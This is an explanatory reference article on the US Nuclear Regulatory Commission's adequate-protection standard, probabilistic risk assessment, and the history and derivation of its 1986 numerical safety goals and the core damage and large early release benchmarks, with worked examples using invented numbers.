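# Numerical safety goals beside a qualitative licensing standard: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice and its use for AI

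## What does the licensing standard require, and what is a risk estimate?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. Congress created it in 1974 to take over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A reactor may run only if the NRC finds reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection, a standard with no number in it. Since 1986 the agency has also had numerical safety goals, under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to certain risks of death that people nearby already face. In many of its decisions, it also uses estimates of how often accidents will happen, which it gets from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

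### Adequate protection, with reasonable assurance

The phrase "adequate protection" comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private industry. According to an NRC history of the period, the Act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the use of atomic energy and to protect the public from radiation.

The standard appears in Section 182 of the Act, now in the U.S. Code's *License applications*, which requires an applicant to submit enough technical information for the Commission to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define "adequate protection". Congress left the AEC to work out a practical meaning from its technical expertise, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the office of the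 expert committee that advises the agency on reactor safety. Other official documents use the phrase "no undue risk", which the NRC treats as equivalent.

In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how the Commission must apply the phrase. Under the Court's reading of the Act, a company gets a construction permit, builds the plant, and then applies for a license to operate it. Before granting that license, the Commission must make a positive finding of adequate protection, even if nobody has shown the plant to be dangerous.

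"Reasonable assurance" describes how sure the Commission has to be. The rule on operating licenses is *Issuance of operating license* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. It requires reasonable assurance that the plant can operate "without endangering the health and safety of the public" and that it will comply with the NRC's regulations. The Act uses "reasonable assurance" and "adequate protection" together in a provision of the U.S. Code on temporary operating licenses. But the rule gives no percentage for "reasonable", and the Act gives no death rate for "adequate".

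Courts have accepted this. When Ralph Nader and others challenged the safety of reactors running under interim rules for emergency cooling, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit (1975) quoted the Commission's admission that it does not claim "assurance" as an absolute. The court faulted the challengers for ignoring the scientific and engineering evidence. A year later it heard a case in which excavation had exposed an inactive geologic fault under a partly built plant. The Environmental Law Reporter (1976) reports that an appeal board within the NRC had required no change to the design, and that the court upheld that decision.

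### How engineers judged reactors before risk models

In a 1956 letter to Congress, which the NRC history reprints in part, the AEC wrote that safety depended on recognizing all the accidents that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, on designing and operating the reactor so that their probability fell to "an acceptable minimum", and on containment and isolation to protect the public if an accident happened anyway. Nobody at the time could calculate that probability, because there was too little operating experience and safety analysis was too new.

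So engineers specified a list of design-basis accidents, which the plant must withstand whatever their probability. The best known is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the fuel escapes. The designer assumes that the pipe has broken, adds other unfavorable assumptions, such as the failure of a safety component, and calculates whether the emergency cooling still keeps the fuel within set limits. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so a real accident of the same kind should be milder than the calculated one. The safety margin is any gap left between the calculated result and the point of failure.

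A rule of this kind is a deterministic requirement. The NRC's online index to its main reactor regulations lists many of these, including acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling and a rule that electrical equipment important to safety must be fit for its environment.

Because the analysis could still be wrong or the list incomplete, the AEC relied on defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of prevention and mitigation, so that safety would not depend on any one of them. Conservative design and careful operation make an accident unlikely. If one happens, emergency cooling protects the fuel, and a strong containment building holds in radioactive material that escapes from it. Siting the plant away from towns and planning for evacuation limit the harm if the containment fails too.

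A dispute over Oyster Creek, a plant in New Jersey, gives a small-scale view of how margins lead to a finding of reasonable assurance. The steel shell around the reactor had corroded. The operator, AmerGen, wanted to renew its license, and a citizens' group argued that the company planned to measure the steel too seldom. As the NRC's decision on the appeal recounts, the licensing board found at least 0.064 inch of steel to spare above the acceptable thickness. It expected no further corrosion, but reckoned that if there were any it would remove at most 0.0035 inch a year, or about 0.014 inch in the four years between measurements. That was well inside the margin, and the board found reasonable assurance. One of its judges accepted every finding but the last: he wanted a further analysis of the shell before he would agree that the required safety factor would hold for the whole period. (In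 2008 inspectors did find a blister in the shell's protective coating. AmerGen calculated that corrosion had taken 0.0034 inch of metal beneath it.)

The board based its argument on thicknesses of steel, and its members could agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether the assurance was reasonable. This approach does not show how much risk remains. According to the NRC history, the agency never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" and never quantified the risk it was implicitly accepting. An engineer also cannot use a list of design-basis accidents to determine which of two weaknesses in a plant matters more.

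### A small event tree

The first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. According to the NRC's history, there had been no quantitative method for assessing the safety of the type of reactor it covered. Critics soon attacked the study, chiefly over how certain its results were, but the method remained in use.

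Severe reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) instead calculates the frequency of a rare accident from the frequencies of more common failures. For this reason, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), who work on risk assessment at the NRC, describe PRA as essentially a form of systems modeling. The analyst starts with an initiating event, which disrupts normal operation and requires the plant to respond. The analyst then identifies which safety systems have to work and what happens if each one fails, and draws the results as a branching diagram called an event tree.

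Here is a small example with invented numbers. The initiating event is a loss of the normal supply of cooling water, which happens 0.1 times per reactor-year, or once in ten years of running one reactor. System A should then start and cool the core, but it fails once in 100 demands. If A fails, system B should take over, but B also fails in 1 of every 50 such cases. If both fail, the fuel is damaged. The containment then holds in nine cases out of ten. In the remaining case, it fails early and allows a large release of radioactive material.

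| Path through the tree | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Core safe |
| A fails, B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.00098 | Core safe |
| A and B fail, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.000018 | Core damage, no large release |
| A and B fail, containment fails early | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.000002 | Core damage and a large early release |

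The four frequencies add up to 0.1, the frequency of the initiating event, because every such event ends in one of the four outcomes. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the last two rows, 0.00002 (2 × 10⁻⁵) per reactor-year. That is, on average, one damaged core in 50,000 years of running one such reactor, or one in 500 years across a fleet of a hundred. The large early release frequency (LERF) is the last row alone, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or one release in 500,000 reactor-years. "Early" means before people nearby can get away.

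A real PRA does this for many initiating events and paths. If *f* is the frequency of an initiating event and *p* is the probability that it leads to core damage, then the CDF is the sum of *f* × *p* over all the initiating events in the model. The sum omits any initiating event that the analyst did not think of.

The figure for system B has to be the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*, which may be much higher than B's ordinary failure rate, because whatever stopped A may stop B as well. Suppose that a shared fault, such as a flooded switch room, disables both systems in one demand out of 1,000. System A's failure rate rises only from 0.01 to about 0.011, but the chance that both systems fail rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0012, and the CDF rises sixfold, to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Much of the work in a PRA goes into finding what backup systems have in common that could make them fail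 together.

### Three levels, and what "mean" means

Analysts divide a PRA into three levels. Level 1 stops at core damage and gives the CDF. Level 2 covers what happens to the damaged fuel and the containment, to estimate how much radioactive material gets out, when, and how often. LERF is a Level 2 result. Level 3 adds the weather, the people living nearby, and how quickly they leave, to estimate doses, deaths and contaminated land. If a large early release at the invented plant would have a 1 in 50 chance of killing a given neighbor, that neighbor's yearly risk of death from such a release is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.02, or four in a hundred million. Only Level 3 estimates the kind of risk that the 1986 health objectives address, but its results also include all the uncertainties from Levels 1 and 2.

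None of the inputs is known exactly, so a careful analyst gives each a range, which produces a range for the CDF too. Suppose the evidence on the invented plant leaves three CDF values equally likely: 2 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. This is nearly four times the middle value, and 90% of it comes from the highest value.

In 1986 the NRC chose to compare mean estimates with its goals. That choice is defensible partly because, as the example shows, a mean rises when the analyst allows for the possibility that things are much worse than expected. But a mean does not show how uncertain the estimate is. A plant with a CDF known to be almost exactly 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ has the same mean as the plant above, whose CDF is much less certain. According to the NRC history, the 1986 policy statement said that using means does not remove the need to quantify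 and understand the uncertainties behind them.

### Which documents bind

Numbers like these turn up in many kinds of NRC document, and it matters a good deal which kind. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* carries a notice that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licenses and orders. In descending order of force, the instruments that matter most here are these:

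| Instrument | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Atomic Energy Act, section 182 | Binds the NRC as well as the companies; only Congress can change it |
| Regulation | The operating-license rule | Binds everyone within its scope; must stay within the statute |
| License condition | Oyster Creek's schedule for measuring its steel | Binds the holder of that license |
| Policy statement | The 1986 safety goals | Tells staff and public how the Commission means to use its judgment; binds no plant |
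| Regulatory guide | Regulatory Guide 1.174, on using PRA when a plant wants to change the basis of its license | Describes a method that the staff accept; a company may propose another |

The binding instruments overlap. Under the Act, every license is subject to all valid NRC regulations, and the paragraphs of one regulation, *Conditions of licenses*, are themselves conditions of nearly every power-reactor license. A company's own commitment can also become a license condition, as AmerGen's inspection schedule at Oyster Creek was to do when the license was renewed.

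In daily practice, the NRC treats compliance with the binding documents as adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, says in an essay drawing on an old licensing appeal board decision that a reactor cannot be in compliance and unsafe, or out of compliance and safe. The Commission's own position, which it approved in 1997, is a little looser. It presumes that a plant in compliance gives adequate protection, but new information, such as the discovery of an unforeseen hazard, can defeat that presumption. The NRC may then rely on the statute to require more than its regulations do.

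### Risk-informed and risk-based

A decision is risk-based if it follows from the risk estimate alone, and risk-informed if the estimate is one input among several. The NRC describes its practice as risk-informed.

Suppose the owner wants to test system B less often, which would raise B's failure rate from 0.02 to 0.03 and the CDF from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the only rule were that the CDF must stay below 10⁻⁴, the owner could go ahead. The owner could also do without a containment, since the CDF doesn't take it into account. A limit on releases would fix that problem, but the decision would still depend on whether 0.03 is right and whether the tree has left out a path. An official making a risk-informed decision looks at the same figures and also asks whether the plant would still meet the regulations, what margins would remain, and whether the layers of defense would still be independent.

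The 1986 policy statement gives risk information that subordinate role, saying it may be "one factor in the licensing decision". Its weight depends on which rules an applicant uses. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, a lawyer's commentary on recent NRC rules, calls probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) largely complementary under the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52. Under Part 53, a voluntary alternative that the NRC affirmed in March 2026, he finds PRA central to the safety classification of equipment and to planning for emergencies and security. An operating license under Part 53 still requires a finding of reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public, and the text in the eCFR uses the same words as the older rule.

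## What did the 1986 safety goals say, and how were the numbers chosen?

In August 1986 the Commission published two qualitative safety goals. The first was that people should be protected well enough from the consequences of reactor operation that they "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The second was that the risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of making electricity by "viable competing technologies", chiefly coal, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

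People can disagree about what a word like "significant" means, so the Commission added two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) as a gauge. Under each objective, a reactor may increase a risk of death that Americans already face by up to 0.1%.

| | Early deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risk | The average individual within 1 mile of the site boundary | The population within 10 miles of the site |
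| Risk from the plant | Reactor accidents | Plant operation |
| Background for comparison | Prompt deaths from all other accidents, about 5 in 10,000 a year | Cancer deaths from all other causes, about 2 in 1,000 a year |
| 0.1% of the background | 5 in 10 million a year | 2 in a million a year |

Early deaths occur soon after a very high dose of radiation, while the cancers appear years later. If nobody lives within a mile of the plant boundary, the analyst assumes that one person lives a mile from it.

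Suppose that 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. About 100 of them die of cancer in an ordinary year, and chance alone moves that count up or down by ten or so. The objective allows the plant an average of one-tenth of a death a year, which no health survey could detect. (The deaths would not come as a steady trickle, though. The average combines a very large chance of no accident with a very small chance of a bad one.)

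Because both objectives are percentages of background risks, they change as those risks change. In 2023 about 223,000 Americans died in accidents and about 613,000 died of cancer, out of a population of about 335 million. The early-death objective therefore becomes 6.7 in 10 million, a third looser than before, and the cancer objective becomes 1.8 in a million, slightly tighter. Reactors had nothing to do with either change. Roughly 100,000 of the accidental deaths were poisonings, most of them drug overdoses, and without these the early-death objective would be about 3.7 in 10 million. An analyst could exclude them on the ground that the objective refers to accidents to which Americans are "generally exposed", but it is odd that the safety expected of a reactor should depend on whether these deaths are counted. If analysts keep the rounded figures of the 1980s, the drift has no practical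 effect, and each objective is a fixed number whose origin the percentage explains.

### From Farmer's criterion to Three Mile Island

The idea of a numerical criterion is older than the first full risk study of reactors. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging a reactor by the frequency and consequences of its possible accidents. He measured the consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine released.

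American proposals in the 1970s settled on a single frequency for serious accidents. According to the NRC history, the AEC's staff suggested in 1973 that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff defined a serious accident as one that exposed people to more than the doses in the siting rules, 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's outside experts, proposed the same frequency to Congress as an interim criterion, but applied it to a much worse accident, one comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

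In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That May, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) recommended that the NRC consider quantitative safety goals. It conceded that decisions would often rest mainly or entirely on engineering judgment, but argued that goals would give that judgment a standard to measure against. A presidential commission and a special group within the NRC then investigated the accident, and both recommended that the agency explain better what it was trying to achieve and how safe it thought reactors should be. The NRC replied that it was ready to write an explicit policy, including what role cost should play. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a memorandum from the NRC's top staff official, traced the 1986 policy to the presidential commission's recommendations.

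### The advisory committee's trial proposal

The Commission invited the ACRS to develop its idea, and in October 1980 the committee proposed a trial set of rules. For each risk, the rules gave a numerical upper limit, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower number that served as the goal.

The first rules concerned the reactor itself. One set a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years, and another limited the chance that a melt, if it happened, would lead to a large release. The committee wanted both because it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than the goal required, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. The containment therefore had to provide the remaining protection.

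For the people living closest to a plant, the ACRS set limits well below the sum of all other risks for any age group, and below the risks from the main competing source of electricity. The limits for early death were five times stricter than those for cancer. The committee based its limit for society as a whole on the estimated deaths from coal pollution, which were 10 to 200 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor can generate in a year. It set the upper limit for a nuclear plant at the bottom of that range, 10 cancer deaths, and the goal at fewer than two.

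It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. An accident with *N* early deaths would count as *N* to the power 1.2, so 100 deaths would count as about 250, and 1,000 as about 4,000.

Finally, a plant that met the other rules would still have to make improvements that were worth their cost, a version of the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The ceiling on spending was $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death, counted with the exponent. For economic damage, it was twice the expected saving. For example, with the exponent, an accident that would kill 1,000 people at once counts as about 4,000 equivalent deaths. If its chance is one in a million each year, multiplying by $5 million per death gives about $20,000 a year. Over thirty years that adds up to $600,000, the most the owner would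 have to spend to eliminate the accident, before adding anything for property. Without the exponent, the figure would be $150,000.

### Rival proposals

The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, wanted the most exposed person's yearly risk of death to be below 1 in 100,000. That limit is 20 times the one in the 1986 early-death objective and five times the one in the cancer objective. The Forum also proposed fewer than 0.1 deaths a year in the population per 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Like the ACRS, it proposed a limit on fuel melting of once in 10,000 reactor-years, because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to be decades apart across the industry. Its members would pay up to $100 to avert each person-rem, the unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed, and it equated this with $1 million per life saved.

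Chauncey Starr, of the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, put more trust in the owners' self-interest. A serious accident ruins an expensive plant, so protecting the investment may require more safety than protecting the neighbors. The regulator would still have to require features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment and remote siting, and check that companies were acting in their own interest. Starr suggested a ceiling of one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the accepted risks of daily life, and a design target of one in 100 million. The factor of 10,000 between them was his allowance for errors in the estimates.

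Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell, engineers at the reactor company General Atomic, stayed closer to Farmer's approach. They drew lines on a graph of frequency against consequence, so that worse accidents had to be rarer. An accident with a frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years could give an individual no more than 5 rem. They offered two lines for the risk to society. At the same frequency, one allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1. Engineering alone gave no basis for choosing between them. They drew a further line for property damage, consistent with what insurers would cover at the time.

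In April 1981 the NRC brought engineers, social scientists and public-interest groups to Palo Alto to discuss how to develop a safety goal. According to the proceedings, *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* (1981), the panel on quantitative goals was puzzled that the proposed limits were "remarkably similar" although the criteria behind them were "largely arbitrary". Because the limits were so similar, the panel thought much of the work of building a consensus was already done.

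That was too generous. The Atomic Industrial Forum and General Atomic had both presented their ideas to an ACRS subcommittee in July 1980, three months before the ACRS submitted its own, so the agreement was not reached independently. Starr's two figures were also so far apart that almost any limit would fit between them. The panel could not agree on the reasoning. Some members wanted to compare nuclear power with its competitors, and others wanted to hold it to a small fraction of all man-made risk. Others wanted to weigh risk against benefit or cost, or to ask what level people would accept. They expected that someone in authority would have to choose and then find out whether the choice was politically acceptable.

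The first panel agreed almost unanimously that ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") had no place in a goal. Its members wrote that no university could survive if it withheld degrees from students who had met every requirement because a little more effort might have made them better. A second panel, on qualitative goals, called the ACRS draft an exemplary beginning but said the NRC could not accept it as written. Its members objected that deaths and illness were too narrow a basis for socially desirable decisions, and that accident probabilities such as one in 10 million are at the edge of what anyone can know.

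### What the Commission kept and dropped

In February 1982 the Commission published a draft for comment. It replaced each of the ACRS's pairs of numbers with a single number and dropped the exponent. The draft included the two 0.1% tests, with the cancer test covering everyone within 50 miles. It also had guidelines that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the NRC should value improvements at $1,000 for each person-rem averted. For example, a new valve that would spare 1,000 people an expected 0.01 rem each would avert 10 person-rem, so it would be worth up to $10,000. The draft kept ALARA in the second qualitative goal.

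The 1983 revision was for a two-year trial, during which nobody was to use the goals in licensing or argue about them in hearings. The Commission removed ALARA from the second goal and limited the $1,000 guideline mainly to plants that missed one of the objectives. A plant that met all the objectives had done enough, much as the Palo Alto panel had wanted.

During the trial, the staff compared a few earlier regulatory decisions with the goals and found the decisions generally consistent with them, though the result depended on how one applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. This is weak evidence that the numbers were right. It mainly suggests that using them would have required little change to what the NRC was already doing.

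In the final statement the Commission dropped both the core-melt objective and the $1,000 guideline. The ACRS had argued for keeping a core-melt figure of one in 10,000 and had warned that cost-benefit analysis might take over safety decisions, so it got its way only on the guideline. It also prevailed over the staff, who had not wanted the health objectives to appear in the policy as separate statements of what the NRC expected. The Commission included them. The NRC later returned to core-melt and dollar figures outside the policy statement, using core damage frequency as a stand-in for the health objectives and dollars per person-rem in the analysis of new requirements.

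The Commission replaced the core-melt number with the aim of providing reasonable assurance that no American reactor would ever suffer severe core damage. This was much more ambitious, since a hundred reactors that each exactly met the old number would have one core melt a century on average, and about a one in four chance of at least one in thirty years. The Commission also proposed, for the staff to examine further, that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release.

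The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported the Commission's approval on June 20, eight weeks after the Chernobyl disaster. Commissioners James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal concurred but attached separate views to the statement. Both wanted numerical limits on accidents at the plant as well as on the risk to people nearby. Asselstine would have required that containment fail in fewer than one in 100 severe core damage accidents. Combined with the core-melt objective that his colleagues had dropped, this gives one release in a million reactor-years, the same figure as the proposed guideline. Bernthal thought the statement left too much unsaid and wanted severe core damage to happen no more than once in 100 years nationwide, on average, and accidents with substantial off-site damage no more than once in 1,000 years. For a fleet of about a hundred reactors, those limits are equivalent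 to once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 reactor-years.

### Why one-tenth of one percent?

The Commission explained that a risk this small would give people who live or work near a plant no special reason for concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so a plant somewhat above the figure is not necessarily dangerous.

This explanation supports a small number, but 0.5% or 0.05% would fit it about as well. Choosing 0.1% was a policy judgment, of the kind the Palo Alto panel had expected. It is easier to defend as a judgment than as a calculation, because an extra risk of one part in a thousand is far smaller than the differences in risk people accept when they choose a job or a place to live.

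The numerical tests are less closely linked to the second goal, which compares nuclear power with competing technologies. The Commission held that the 0.1% ratio reflected both goals, but neither test involves coal or any other source of electricity. The ACRS had counted deaths per kilowatt-hour for both nuclear power and its competitors, but after 1986 the comparison had no separate number.

A yearly average can also hide short periods of much higher risk. If a plant spends three days a year at a hundred times its usual risk, its yearly average rises by only about 80%, and it may still meet both objectives comfortably. Staff at the NRC (1998) suggested that it might be appropriate to add a goal for such temporary conditions, and gave the example of a stage of some shutdowns when operators lower the water level in the reactor's cooling system.

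### Counting the population

The ACRS pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective is a test of individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people the accident affects. If 5,000 people live within ten miles of one plant and 500,000 within ten miles of another, the limit of two in a million allows an average of 0.01 cancer deaths a year from the first plant and one a year from the second. The objective refers to a population, and readers often take it for the test of the societal goal.

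The committee made this remark while supporting the change from 50 miles to 10, which made the test stricter in one respect. A hypothetical plant might cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year among 50,000 people within ten miles, and another 0.1 among two million people farther out. The risk within ten miles is two in a million, exactly at the limit. Averaged over the full 50 miles, the risk is about one in ten million, or one-twentieth of the limit, because the distant population dilutes the average. The smaller circle therefore protects nearby residents better, but it leaves half of this plant's expected deaths out of the test.

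The Commission replied that most of the significant exposure would occur within ten miles. It also relied on a long-standing preference for sites away from large populations, and on emergency planning. Siting and emergency planning protect people, but they do not measure total harm. The $1,000 guideline would have measured it, because person-rem add up across everyone exposed. An improvement near a city would therefore have been worth more than the same improvement in a desert. The Commission removed both that guideline and the ACRS's limits on total deaths, which were the parts of the scheme that took account of how many people would be harmed.

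### Land, fuel and sabotage

A plant can meet both health objectives and still be able to make a region uninhabitable. If the evacuation goes well, few people die, and the objectives do not count the loss of the evacuated towns and farms. In 1980, the ACRS discussed the loss of an important aquifer or rich farmland, but proposed no goal because it had no sound basis for a specific limit. Members of the quantitative panel at the NRC workshop wanted the goals to include the financial effect on society, and General Atomic had shown one way to set such a limit.

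In the 1986 statement, the Commission mentioned evacuation and contaminated property as reasons for preventing core damage but set no limit on either. The difficulty of finding a limit was a fair excuse in 1980, but it is less convincing for a policy issued a few months after Chernobyl. In 1998 the NRC staff cited that accident as evidence that environmental damage can be a major part of the harm to society. This is the most important of the omissions because better evacuation can bring a plant within the objectives without reducing land contamination.

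The Commission left out the fuel cycle, including mining, enrichment and waste, saying it had examined those risks separately and found them quite small. From 1983, the goals covered routine emissions, but the Commission thought them too small to need analysis at every plant.

The Commission excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material for another reason. In 1983 it wrote that there was no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to do everything necessary to keep it very low. The 1986 statement repeats the exclusion in nearly the same terms, with the qualification "at present". The exclusion is defensible because saboteurs choose their targets and adapt to the defenses, and a history of equipment failures gives little idea of how often they will try. But leaving sabotage out lowers the risk estimate without making the plant any safer, and the ACRS had listed sabotage among its reasons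 for doubting that anyone could prove a very low frequency of core melt.

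## How do core damage and release frequencies stand in for the health objectives?

Comparing a plant directly with the 1986 health objectives requires a Level 3 PRA, whose results depend on the site as well as the reactor. Two identical reactors can get different results because one is near a town with worse roads for evacuation. CDF depends mainly on the plant. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), a paper from the NRC's top staff official to the Commissioners, adds that the public may find a limit on core damage easier to understand than a limit on health risk, and that the CDF estimate does not depend on the highly variable events after the core melts.

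In a 1996 letter, the ACRS argued that relying only on the health objectives was impractical for routine decisions about individual plants. It said that limits on the frequencies of core damage and large early releases could give assurance that a plant met the objectives without a full calculation each time. A quantity used this way is called a surrogate.

### Four levels, and tests for the lower ones

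In May 1987 the ACRS proposed arranging the NRC's goals in four levels. The qualitative goals came first, then the health objectives, then the Commission's proposed guideline of less than one large release in a million reactor-years. The fourth level had three objectives for the plant itself. Core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years at "all but a few existing plants", and fewer than one core melt in ten should lead to a large release. The third would have measured how well the company ran the plant, because the risk models of the time mainly represented its design. The committee left it undeveloped, and in 1990 the Commission told the staff to treat the quality of operation as a major uncertainty. When the staff adopted the hierarchy in 1989, they put only CDF at the fourth level.

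According to the NRC history, the ACRS also said that a lower-level objective should be consistent with the level above, simpler than it, and helpful in showing that plants meet the safety goals. It should apply to many plants, fit the way analysts already do PRAs, and make sense to the public. It should not be so conservative that it creates "a de facto new policy". A regulator that replaces a health objective with a much stricter surrogate tightens its safety policy without announcing or defending the change.

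In June 1990 the Commission accepted a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations on accident prevention. For the next generation of water-cooled reactors, it also had no objection to a conditional containment failure probability of 0.1, meaning a 1 in 10 chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged. It said neither figure was to become a requirement.

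A safety improvement can make a plant fail a benchmark based on conditional probability. The invented plant in the first section of this reference has a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and its containment fails in one-tenth of those accidents, so it just meets the 0.1 figure. Suppose that better pumps halve the frequency of the accidents that the containment would have survived, from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, and don't affect the rest. The CDF falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the frequency of releases does not change, but the containment now fails in 18% of core damage accidents, which exceeds the benchmark. The Commission told the staff to apply the figure in a way that would not discourage prevention, and to consider a deterministic alternative if a designer proposed one. In 1993 it approved a deterministic goal to go with the 0.1 figure for designs that rely on natural forces such as gravity for cooling. Under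 that goal, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents.

These benchmarks did not settle every argument about containment. In 1997 Westinghouse said that its AP600 reactor met the NRC's criteria, including the safety goals, and did not need a spray system to wash radioactive particles out of the containment air. The staff wanted one because they were unsure how well natural processes would remove the particles. The ACRS supported the staff. It wrote that if analysts could quantify all the uncertainties, comparing the design with limits on CDF and large early releases would be a fairly straightforward way to decide, but that much of the uncertainty remained unquantified.

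### The large release that nobody could define

The 1986 guideline still lacked a definition of a large release. In 1989 the staff suggested defining it as any release that could cause an early death off the site. The same quantity of material might then be large at one site and not at another. The Commission asked for a definition based on the plant alone. It knew that the guideline was stricter than the health objectives, but it thought the difference was within a factor of ten and accepted this to keep the goal simple. The staff then proposed to define a large release as the amount of radioactivity that could kill at least one person at a representative site. The Commission approved, and the staff set out to calculate the amount.

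In May 1993 they reported that they could not make the guideline work. With the frequency fixed at one in a million, the guideline would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, however they defined a large release.

A made-up example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release is just big enough to kill one of them. If such a release happens once in a million years, the average neighbor's risk is one in a billion a year. The early-death objective allows 500 in a billion. A definition that covered only much worse releases would narrow the gap. If everyone within the mile had a 3% chance of dying, which is about the worst case in the study the NRC later used for LERF, the neighbor's risk would be 30 in a billion, and the guideline would be about 17 times stricter than the objective. "Several orders of magnitude"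 therefore seems too strong for the worst releases, but even for those the gap exceeds the factor of ten that the Commission had been willing to accept.

The ACRS supported stopping the work. It argued that a definition would either replace the existing goals or, if it agreed with them, be redundant. The redundancy objection is odd, because a surrogate is supposed to be redundant and is useful because it is easier to calculate. The committee's better reason was that the CDF and containment benchmarks already served as surrogates. The Commission ended the effort in June 1993.

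The guideline remained in place after the effort to define "large release" ended, so developers of new designs still had to address it. For its advanced boiling-water reactor, General Electric left the term undefined. The company chose a radiation dose that it considered much less than large, and concluded that a design within that limit must meet the goal. In 2012 the Commission approved the staff's proposal that each new plant should switch to LERF by the time it first loads fuel.

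### Large early releases

The term "large early release frequency" comes from a guide that the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute published in 1995. In 1988 the NRC had asked each operator to look for its plant's vulnerabilities to severe accidents. Most had responded by doing PRAs, of varying quality, and now wanted to use the results to justify changes to their plants. The institute counted an unfiltered release as large and early if the containment failed no later than four hours after the melting core broke through the reactor vessel, with an opening big enough to empty the containment's atmosphere within an hour. It also counted unfiltered releases that bypassed the containment.

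Two years later the NRC staff adopted the term for a draft guide on changes to plants' licenses. They defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release before people close to the plant have effectively evacuated, so that it could cause early health effects. They proposed a benchmark frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

LERF succeeded where the large-release guideline had failed largely because the staff first described the kind of release that kills people quickly, then asked how often it could happen before a plant would exceed the early-death objective. For the earlier guideline, they had started with a frequency and looked for a quantity of radioactivity to match it.

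LERF also allows weak containment if core damage is rare enough, which the conditional probability limit of 0.1 does not. A plant with a CDF of one in a million and a containment that always fails early has a LERF of one in a million, well within the benchmark, but its conditional failure probability is 1, ten times the limit. The ACRS liked the conditional figure in 1993 because it could prevent a combination of "great core protection but marginal containment performance". With LERF, the NRC has to rely on defense in depth to rule out that combination.

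### Deriving the two benchmarks

A neighbor's yearly risk of early death is the sum, over all kinds of large early release, of each kind's yearly frequency times the chance that such a release kills the neighbor. If *p* is the highest of those chances, this risk is at most LERF × *p*. The early-death objective is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, so a plant with a LERF of 10⁻⁵ a year meets it if *p* is no more than 0.05.

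*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), a report for a group that promotes advanced reactors, retraces the NRC's calculation. The staff took *p* from a Level 3 PRA of the Surry plant in Virginia, which gave a value of about 0.03 for the worst early release. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁷ by 0.03 gives a maximum LERF of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵, which the staff rounded down to 10⁻⁵.

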